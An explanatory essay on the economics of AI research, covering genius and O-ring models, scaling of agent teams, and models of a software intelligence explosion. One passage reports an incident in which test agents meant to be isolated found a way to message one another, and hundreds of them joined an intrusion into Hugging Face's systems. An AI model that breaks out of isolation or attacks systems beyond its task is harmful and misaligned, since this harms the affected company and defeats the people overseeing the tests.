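The opposite view is that a few exceptional people make discoveries that ordinary workers would not. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, build a model of this. Questions are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with one known answer in the middle. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so a routine worker can extrapolate from the known one. The guess becomes less reliable with distance, and its expected value is

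value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − d/b

where d is the distance from the known answer. Beyond the distance b, a guess would do more harm than good, so the routine worker declines to answer and contributes nothing. A genius works out the exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of the distance:

value of a genius's answer = 1 − η · d²

Here η measures how hard it is to create new knowledge. The table shows the results if b is 0.2 and η is 2.

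| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If there are only a few geniuses, a manager should give them questions at the edge of what routine workers can answer, where geniuses have the largest advantage. The hardest questions are a worse use of their time because they take so much effort. If routine workers answer every question they can, the answers are worth 0.2 in total, and hiring more routine workers adds nothing. With enough geniuses to answer every question, the total is 0.83, more than four times as much.

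Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are somewhat less efficient than human ones. Human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. At first the routine workers keep their old questions, because organisations are slow to reassign work. They eventually lose all of these questions if η for the AI is no higher than 1/b², which is 25 in this example. This is a very weak condition, because it only requires that AI can answer a question at the edge of the routine workers' range without a loss. Any AI that can profitably go beyond that range therefore also takes over everything within it.

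That result depends on leaving out wages and the price of running AI. On questions close to the known answer, a genius is hardly better than a routine worker, so a firm would choose whichever was cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a genius's answer disappears after use. In reality, once the answer at a distance of 0.2 is public, routine workers can extrapolate from it to questions they could not attempt before. The model leaves out this benefit, which is one of the main reasons discoveries are valuable. Agrawal and colleagues also offer no evidence for their assumption that routine workers contribute nothing beyond a certain distance.

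Whether today's AI counts as a genius depends on the field. It can do mathematics that ordinary experts cannot, but the evidence is weaker in AI research. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's staff say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun earlier in 2026, the two best models sped up the training by only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

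Genius-level AI may not be worth much to a firm that cannot use it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans's warning that an AI's solution can look convincing on paper but fail in practice because of poor data, governance or human factors. He adds that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed demand. The model shows why this could happen. If all of a firm's questions lie within 0.05 of a known answer, replacing every routine worker with a genius raises the value of the answers by only 14 per cent. If most jobs are like this, we would expect Cowen's observation about wages, but better AI could still bring an enormous return in research, where the questions are much further from known answers.

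## Whether more workers can replace better ones

When researchers are measured in efficiency units, enough weak ones can always match a strong one. Tadepalli illustrates how odd this is with Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If Radford is worth 1,000 first-year students, then 1,001 of them would do more research than he would. If he is worth more, it only takes more students. Economists had reasons to doubt this kind of arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI.

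### Superstars and weak links

Rosen (1981), in *The Economics of Superstars*, asked why small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. Part of his answer is that hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to one outstanding performance. In his formal model, this is because every performance takes up the same amount of the listener's time, however good it is. The price a performer can charge is then

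price = v · z − s

where z is the quality of the performance, v is the value of one unit of quality and s is the value of the listener's time. If v is $30 and s is $20, a singer of quality 1 can charge $10 and a singer of quality 2 can charge $40. Nobody would listen to a singer below quality 0.67, even for free. If s were zero, price would be proportional to quality and the model would reduce to efficiency units.

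Much AI output has the same kind of fixed cost, because someone has to check it. If reading a report takes $20 worth of a manager's time and the report is worth $15, the company loses $5 on each one the manager reads, even if the AI writes it for free. Producing more of these reports doesn't help.

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) considers production in which one weak step can spoil the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each, and q is the probability that a worker makes no serious mistake. Leaving out capital, the formula is

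expected output = B · n · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. The table shows how much of the maximum a team produces if all its workers are equally good.

| Quality of each worker | Ten tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.00000002% |

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker on a task with several poor ones. If a worker of quality 0.5 replaces one member of the best ten-person team, output falls from 90 to 46 per cent of the maximum, and the other nine cannot make up the loss.

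A firm could still set up more teams. On the ten-task job, about eight teams of workers of quality 0.8 produce as much as one team of workers of quality 0.99, although each worker is only about a fifth worse. On the 100-task job, matching the better team would take 1.8 billion of the worse ones. A firm can therefore make up for lower quality with many more workers when the job is short, but not when it is long.

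More workers can replace better ones if someone can catch the mistakes. Suppose three workers of quality 0.8 attempt each task separately, and a checker always recognises a correct attempt. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, so together they do better than a single worker of quality 0.99, however many tasks the job has. This requires the workers' mistakes to be independent, because extra attempts don't help if everyone fails at the same point.

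### Converting better researchers into extra ones

Some models of AI progress still measure research labour as a single number. Davidson and Houlden use one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) to simulate AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Because the model has only one number for labour, they must convert any gain in researchers' ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers.

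They define a doubling of software as an improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI. If the AI becomes smarter or faster instead, they count the improvement as the number of extra copies that would have sped up AI research by the same amount.

The exchange rate is based on a case in which researchers find an algorithm that makes training twice as efficient, and the developer uses it to train a better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, so they count each copy of the better model as four copies of the old one.

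Their central result depends on this figure. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort doubles software more than once. They start with an estimate of 1.4 doublings from computer vision, multiply it by an exchange rate of 2 to account for better models, and arrive at 1.2 after four further adjustments. With the same proportional adjustments, an exchange rate of 1.7 gives 1.0, and an exchange rate of 1 gives 0.6, which would mean that progress slows down.

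The model also includes a penalty for working in parallel, the same λ as in Jones's equation for ideas. With λ at 0.6, 30 copies do only 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as much research as one. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to research labour and half to the computing power used in experiments, so they take the square root of this figure. Thirty times as many researchers therefore speed up progress by a factor of 2.8. Researchers who think 30 times as fast avoid the penalty and speed up progress by a factor of 5.5.

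To show where this could lead, they consider six years' worth of AI progress at recent rates, starting from 30,000 AI researchers that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast. By the end there are 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Each also surpasses the top human expert by three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one.

Critics complain that the inputs to such calculations are guesses. Davidson and Houlden largely concede this. They write that "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence the results and that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

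Davidson defends the conversion by arguing that only small steps need converting. We have to estimate how many extra copies of the current model would be as useful as a slightly better one, not how many students equal Radford. This is a good reply as long as extra copies still contribute something, because if they add nothing, no number of them can equal even a slightly better model.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so six years of overall progress amounts to 48 doublings, or a factor of about 280 trillion. The number of copies in their illustration grows only a thousandfold, so each final researcher is equivalent in the model to about 280 billion of the original ones. That figure holds only if the exchange rate between more researchers and better ones stays roughly right through all 48 doublings, far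 beyond the range of any experiment.

### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) replaces the single number with two, competence and coordination. Competence is how well workers do their tasks, and it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well they work together, and it determines how output changes as the firm grows.

Their worked example has two tasks, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. For a coder alone it is

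2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A writer alone also scores 1.8. If they work together, their average is 5 at both tasks, so their competence is 5.

Output per worker in a firm of m people is then

competence × e^(1.75 · m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where c is coordination, which is 0.75 for both coders and writers. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and soon levels off. The third is the growing cost of keeping everyone informed. Output per worker is highest in a firm of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 people, which comes to six.

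| Workers | Competence | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| Six coders and six writers in one firm | 5 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| The same twelve people in two firms | 5 | 13.8 | 165.3 |

Better coordination raises the best firm size, but greater competence does not change it. With coordination at 0.9, the best firm has 16 or 17 people, and at 0.99 it has 174. Above 1, output per worker rises without limit as the firm grows, so one huge firm can outproduce any number of small ones. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little "ad hoc", so the distinction between competence and coordination matters more than the number six.

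In this example, a firm needs fairly few extra workers to make up for not having better-matched ones. A single firm with about 19 coders produces as much as one with three coders and three writers. This works only because coders can write a little. If they scored zero at writing, their competence would be zero, and no number of them would produce anything. How well more workers can replace better ones therefore depends more on whether they can do every necessary task at all than on how good they are on average.

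The last two rows of the table also show that a limit on the size of a firm does not limit the size of the economy. Once a firm reaches its best size, additional workers can form another one, and total output keeps growing in proportion to the number of workers. This works for products that customers can buy separately, but not for a single proof or new AI model, where a hundred small firms might all produce the same unfinished work.

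### Why copies share the same weaknesses

In the model of Imas and colleagues, teams of people can outperform an AI that beats the average person, because people with different strengths can cover for each other's gaps, while copies of one AI model all have the same gaps. Suppose an AI scores 3 at both coding and writing. It is better than any coder or writer working alone, but a thousand copies still average 3 at each task, so their competence is 3. A human coder and a human writer together have a competence of 5.

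The checking that made three mediocre workers better than one excellent one also works less well when the workers share weaknesses. Copies of a language model do vary between attempts, because the model chooses its words partly at random. This lets them catch each other's careless slips, but not mistakes caused by something the model doesn't know or consistently misunderstands.

An incident in July 2026 shows how shared beliefs can spread. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and held the same false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The copies didn't correct one another, presumably because they were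 all inclined to make the same mistake.

Developers can reduce the problem by combining different models, but this is less convenient than copying one model. Identical copies also have an advantage over people because they can pass on an entire codebase or chain of reasoning, while people have to summarise what they know. Whether AI teams already do this well is an empirical question.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

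Extra agents are most useful when their results can be added together. Anthropic had agents search software for security flaws and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw the team submitted was genuine and new. The coordinated team found new flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run.

Research more often needs one very good result than many acceptable ones. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

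average + a(N) × standard deviation

where a(N) grows very slowly:

| Number of attempts | a(N) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |

If Radford's typical idea is five standard deviations better than the average student's, it would take about two million students to come up with one as good. Someone would also have to recognise it. It would take fewer students if very good ideas were more common than a normal distribution implies.

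Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* to explain a series of experiments. They gave agents 12 difficult tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof, and let each agent work for 12 hours. A program scored every attempt and kept the best. Most of the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

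The first 50 independent agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that all 100 did. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. On the proof task, the best independent agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues put all 100 agents in one team, that team scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 per cent.

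This fits the model of Imas and colleagues well. Teams have a best size, beyond which additional agents help more in a separate team. In terms of the formula, sharing notes raises the average result, and running several teams makes use of the variation between them.

Wang and colleagues also compared teams of the small model with agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger and more expensive model, at the same total cost. The small model's teams won on four of eight tasks. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team, but eight teams, which cost as much as five agents, scored 52 while the five agents scored 48. The stronger model's results varied little from run to run, so running it more times added little. This is good evidence that more workers can replace better ones when a program can score every attempt, but it doesn't show what happens when judging an idea takes as much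 skill as having it.

Other studies measure how much time a team saves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises *Swarm scaling*, in which the Oxford researcher Toby Ord reports that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. In general, ten times as many agents achieved as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Davidson and Houlden had assumed 0.6, the middle of this range, a year earlier.

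Imas and colleagues treat Ord's exponent as a measure of how output grows with the size of a team. This overstates the gain from adding agents if a single agent's results improve slowly with time, because the exponent measures only how much longer one agent would need to run to match the team. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show the difference between getting results sooner and getting better results. According to Understanding AI, 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten.

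The best-known success of a large team is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run. If Ord's exponent held at that scale, which nobody has tested, a single agent would have needed between one and six years. OpenAI never tried a single agent, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work together. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, has said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He gives less than a tenth of the credit to the use of many agents and the rest to the model's strength.

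However, a September 2026 study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Understanding AI, found that teams of agents scored higher on certain tests than single agents with plenty of time and resources. One task was completed only by a team. If this result holds more widely, teams can do things that a lone agent cannot do at any speed, but the evidence so far is only a few examples.

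Earlier results were less favourable to teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, noted that teams seemed to improve steadily with size on short, self-contained tests, reaching 89 per cent on a set of programming exercises with five agents. They doubted that this would carry over to longer work, in which agents have to act, see what happens and adjust. They compared five ways of organising agents, using models from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude families. On planning tasks whose steps had to happen in order, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent. Agents that worked without coordination amplified errors by up to 17 times.

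Imas and colleagues also cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which found failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent for teams of agents. Common causes were agents working at cross purposes, losing information when they handed over work, and failing to check results properly. These rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI started training its models to work with other agents.

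How agents communicate can matter as much as how many there are. Hu, Qian and colleagues (*AgentFugue*, 2026) paired agents through a separate model that condensed each one's progress into notes for the other. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this raised one model's score from 36 to 50 per cent and a stronger model's from 56 to 71. Two other ways of pairing the same models raised scores by at most nine points. Even with the notes, two copies of the weaker model scored lower than one copy of the stronger model.

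*Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains at larger numbers of agents. Going from 2 agents to 64 raised GPT-5.4's score on a mathematics competition from 58 to 68 per cent, or about two points per doubling. Communication also becomes a burden. In the agent organisations that *Avalon-M1* examines, the amount of code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grew faster.

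It is less clear whether a team needs a manager. Wang and colleagues found that their teams did worse when one agent assigned the work. But Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes teams at the coding company Cursor in which a strong model plans and cheaper ones do most of the coding. Cursor asked them to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that after four hours all four combinations of models, two of which paired a strong planner with cheaper workers, passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests. The results may differ because the manager in the first study was no better than the agents it managed. Cursor's result also suggests that in much software work, weak workers do less damage than Kremer's formula implies, since tests can catch their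 mistakes before they spoil the product.

Naam argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel researchers than these experiments show. His main example is the paper by Chan and colleagues, in which doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of researchers makes it improve only 1.23 times as fast. Naam is right that the gap is very large, but effective labour in Chan's paper includes the quality of the labour, whereas the experiments vary only the number of agents. He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This difference probably reflects a shortage of computing power for experiments as well as the limits of the agents.

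### Training a better model or running one for longer

A developer with spare computing power can train a better model, or run its existing model for longer or more often. Early estimates suggested these were close substitutes. Andy Jones (2021) found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that, for programs playing the board game Hex, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much computing during play. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small language model with extra computing at run time could outperform a model 14 times its size, provided the small model already solved such problems some of the time.

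Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from a board game and from models that predate today's agents. Snell's condition still matters, because repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

Current agents gain steadily less from longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens added no more than it would have if the agent had restarted many times and kept the best result. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that extending an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked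 together for 6 hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours, scored about five points higher.

Training can have poor returns too. Ord has argued that using about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has the same effect as using 100 times as much to run the model. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate thin.

Even so, which option is cheaper also depends on how much the model is used, because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. At the rate for Hex, ten times as much training cuts running costs by 93 per cent, which saves money if the developer was spending at least ten times as much on running the model as on training it. At Ord's rate, extra reinforcement learning saves money only if the developer was spending about 10,000 times as much on running the model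 as on reinforcement learning. In both cases, the more copies a developer runs, the more it gains from improving each one.

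## A model in which both the number and the abilities of AI researchers must grow

The number of AI researchers and their abilities rarely grow at the same rate, so Tadepalli built a model of AI research to find out what happens when one lags. He asks when AI progress would become a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the developer adds no chips or human researchers. In his model, this happens only if the supply of AI labour and the range of tasks it can do both grow fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

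### Research as a set of tasks

As before, AI can do a share α of research tasks, L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour. Tadepalli calls X effective compute, because it equals the developer's stock of inference compute multiplied by its efficiency.

If AI labour is plentiful, AI does all the tasks it can, so each of them receives X/α units of work and each remaining task receives L/(1 − α). The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. At 0.5, research output is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, which gives the formula used earlier:

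R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

Suppose human labour L is 1, AI labour X is 10 and AI can do half the tasks. Each automated task gets 20 units of work and each human task gets 2, so research output is 3.64, compared with 1 without AI. With ten times as many AI workers, each automated task gets 200 units, but each human task still gets 2, and output rises only to 3.96. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the humans concentrate on the remaining tenth and give each of those tasks 10 units. The same tenfold increase in AI labour then raises output from 11.0 to 55.

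| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11.0 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

With 10 units of AI labour (X) and 1 unit of human labour (L), raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to research output. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, so each one gets less labour. The labour on each automated task falls from 20 units when AI can do half of the tasks to 11 when it can do 90 per cent. Once the share passes X/(L + X), which is 91 per cent here, it makes sense for some humans to go back to tasks that AI can already do. Research output then stays at L + X, or 11, however many more tasks AI learns.

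### The two conditions for an explosion

AI progress feeds back into research through both α and X. Tadepalli uses Jones's equation for ideas, with A now standing for the level of AI technology (and leaving out a constant):

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

He assumes that better technology improves both margins at constant rates:

X = constant · A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

When A rises by 1 per cent, AI labour grows by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent.

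Research output can never exceed the total amount of labour, L + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. Putting this into Jones's equation, the growth rate of A can rise no faster than A^(λη − β). It can keep rising only if

λη > β

Output also cannot exceed the ceiling that the human tasks impose, which is the last column of the table. For any elasticity below one, the ceiling is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), so it grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)). This gives the other condition:

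λμ/(1 − σ) > β

Both limits apply at once, so in the long run research output grows only as fast as the lower one. Dividing each condition by β gives two measures of returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

task-share returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The model has one parameter for the limit on the number of AI researchers and another for the limit on their abilities. Each parameter is the number of times its limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If either is below one, a round of research eventually brings less improvement than the next, harder round requires, and progress slows. An explosion requires both to be above one.

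Eth and Davidson's model starts after AI has taken over all research, so it has only an efficiency condition. In Tadepalli's model, some human tasks always remain, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks quickly enough. This condition is useful in practice because people can measure the speed of automation now, before it is complete.

### From time horizons to the automated task share

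Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each one, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company released only totals. He instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours researchers spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

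How quickly this share grows depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli uses a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would not be available in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

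The estimate of k is weak. It comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the cut-off is one hour instead of four, k drops to 0.52 and each doubling removes only 30 per cent of the remaining human work. METR also chose the tasks to test AI systems, and there is little reason to expect their lengths to match those of the tasks a researcher does in a year.

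### The calibration

The level of AI technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. But if research labour and AI technology have both grown at steady rates, the returns are ratios of growth rates that people can observe:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

task-share returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

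Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI developers grows about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For the elasticity of substitution he uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, because no one has estimated it for AI research. He repeats the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range.

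| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Task-share returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. In 37 per cent, the task share grew fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not.

Efficiency can quickly become the constraint on research. Suppose, for example, that AI can do half the tasks and there are ten units of AI labour for each human researcher. At the central estimates, doubling cumulative research raises AI labour from 10 units to 21, while the ceiling set by human tasks rises from 6 to 65. Before the doubling, research is limited by a shortage of humans for the tasks AI cannot do, and afterwards by a shortage of AI labour.

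Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, and all the other inputs together account for 24 per cent. Half the weight in Tadepalli's figure goes to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues from the prices of open models, which by itself would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The other half is divided equally between three estimates of progress in training. One of these would give returns of only 0.10, because it counts only improvements that work at any scale of training, and most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 were larger at larger scales. Without this low estimate, the central estimate would be about 1.26.

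One reason to include the low estimate is that improvements that help only with more chips would matter little when the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were buying more chips every year. If they could not buy more, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they had. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how much improvement they would find.

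The task-share estimate is less reliable than it looks, and Anthropic's totals allow a rough check. Tasks over four hours make up 74 per cent of the working time in METR's set. Tadepalli's formula implies that an AI with a 12-hour horizon, which Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026, should be able to do about 82 per cent of research work. But Chan and colleagues report that AI completed only 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

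Part of the gap must come from slow adoption, because a company does not immediately hand over everything AI could do. Tadepalli's calibration uses only the growth of the share, not its level, but that growth was also slower at Anthropic. At Anthropic's pace between March and August, the human share would halve in a year, while the calibration implies that it falls by more than nine tenths. Using Anthropic's pace in Tadepalli's formula cuts the task-share returns from 3.45 to about 0.96. Five months of data from one company cannot establish the true rate, but they suggest that efficiency may not be the only condition in doubt.

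### Why 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion

The 49 per cent figure is the share of simulations that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. For the elasticity of substitution, he treats every value from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely, which mostly reflects how little anyone knows about it. Every simulation also assumes that the model is correct, so the figure doesn't account for anything the model leaves out.

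The threshold of one is also less important than it sounds, because any returns above it count as an explosion, however slowly progress speeds up. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research speeds up progress by only about 5 per cent. If AI does most of the research and starts from the recent pace of progress, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast, even if researchers never duplicated each other's work. With returns of 1.36, it would take less than three years. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to AI research after full automation, and calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

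Progress could also speed up enormously without meeting the conditions. Suppose AI never learns to do 5 per cent of research. The task-share condition then fails, because the ceiling on research output stops rising. But at an elasticity of 0.5, that ceiling is 400 times what humans could produce alone, so there might be years of very rapid progress before the ceiling limited it.

Tadepalli notes that whenever his model produces an explosion, AI technology also becomes infinitely advanced by some finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, each round takes time because a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and deploy it. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.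 Progress can still accelerate faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any given date. The largest training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can improve an existing model without repeating the whole run.

Ord also argues that models in which only efficiency grows describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards such models as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. Tadepalli's model includes some growth in ability by letting AI take on new tasks, but only tasks that humans can already do.

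### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model uses chips only to run AI researchers. In reality, researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and he names this need as one of the biggest potential obstacles his model omits.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When the price of computing relative to wages fell by 1 per cent, computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. This is an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough for a large AI workforce to make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

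Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can run more experiments. A fixed supply of chips would then prevent an explosion unless each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that discoveries help that much.

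Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments that a company could run constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of one, when they calculate the price of computing differently.

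Even an intermediate elasticity of one would be a serious obstacle to an explosion. Tadepalli cites figures that put computing at about two thirds of research spending. Counting computing as a research input would raise the measured growth of inputs and lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. With a fixed number of chips, only the remaining third of the inputs could grow, which would lower returns further, to 0.27. Even the top of his range for efficiency progress would give returns of only about 0.6.

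The most promising way to avoid this bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can reliably predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test a thousand times smaller, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's conclusion would still hold if this ratio stayed constant, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions would loosen the constraint every year. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and conclude that the evidence on whether computing is a bottleneck is mixed.

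### Quality within a task and research judgement

Tadepalli still lets quantity make up for quality within a single task. Once AI can choose research directions acceptably, a thousand acceptable choices count as much as one that is a thousand times better. This is hard to believe for the few decisions that determine what everyone else works on.

The model therefore understates the effect of superhuman research judgement. It treats better judgement as greater efficiency on a single task, so other tasks would soon limit the gain. But good judgement also makes the other tasks more productive. If a better choice of direction lets a laboratory run one experiment instead of ten, the laboratory needs only a tenth of the coding, analysis and chips. Tadepalli acknowledges that he leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which plays a large part in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Including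 it would make an explosion more likely, and better judgement could also ease the shortage of computing for experiments.

There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. But choosing a better next step is easier than coming up with a new line of research, and OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models.

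### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the quality of AI researchers from their number, but they combine the two in a simple product:

effective AI labour = C^γ · K

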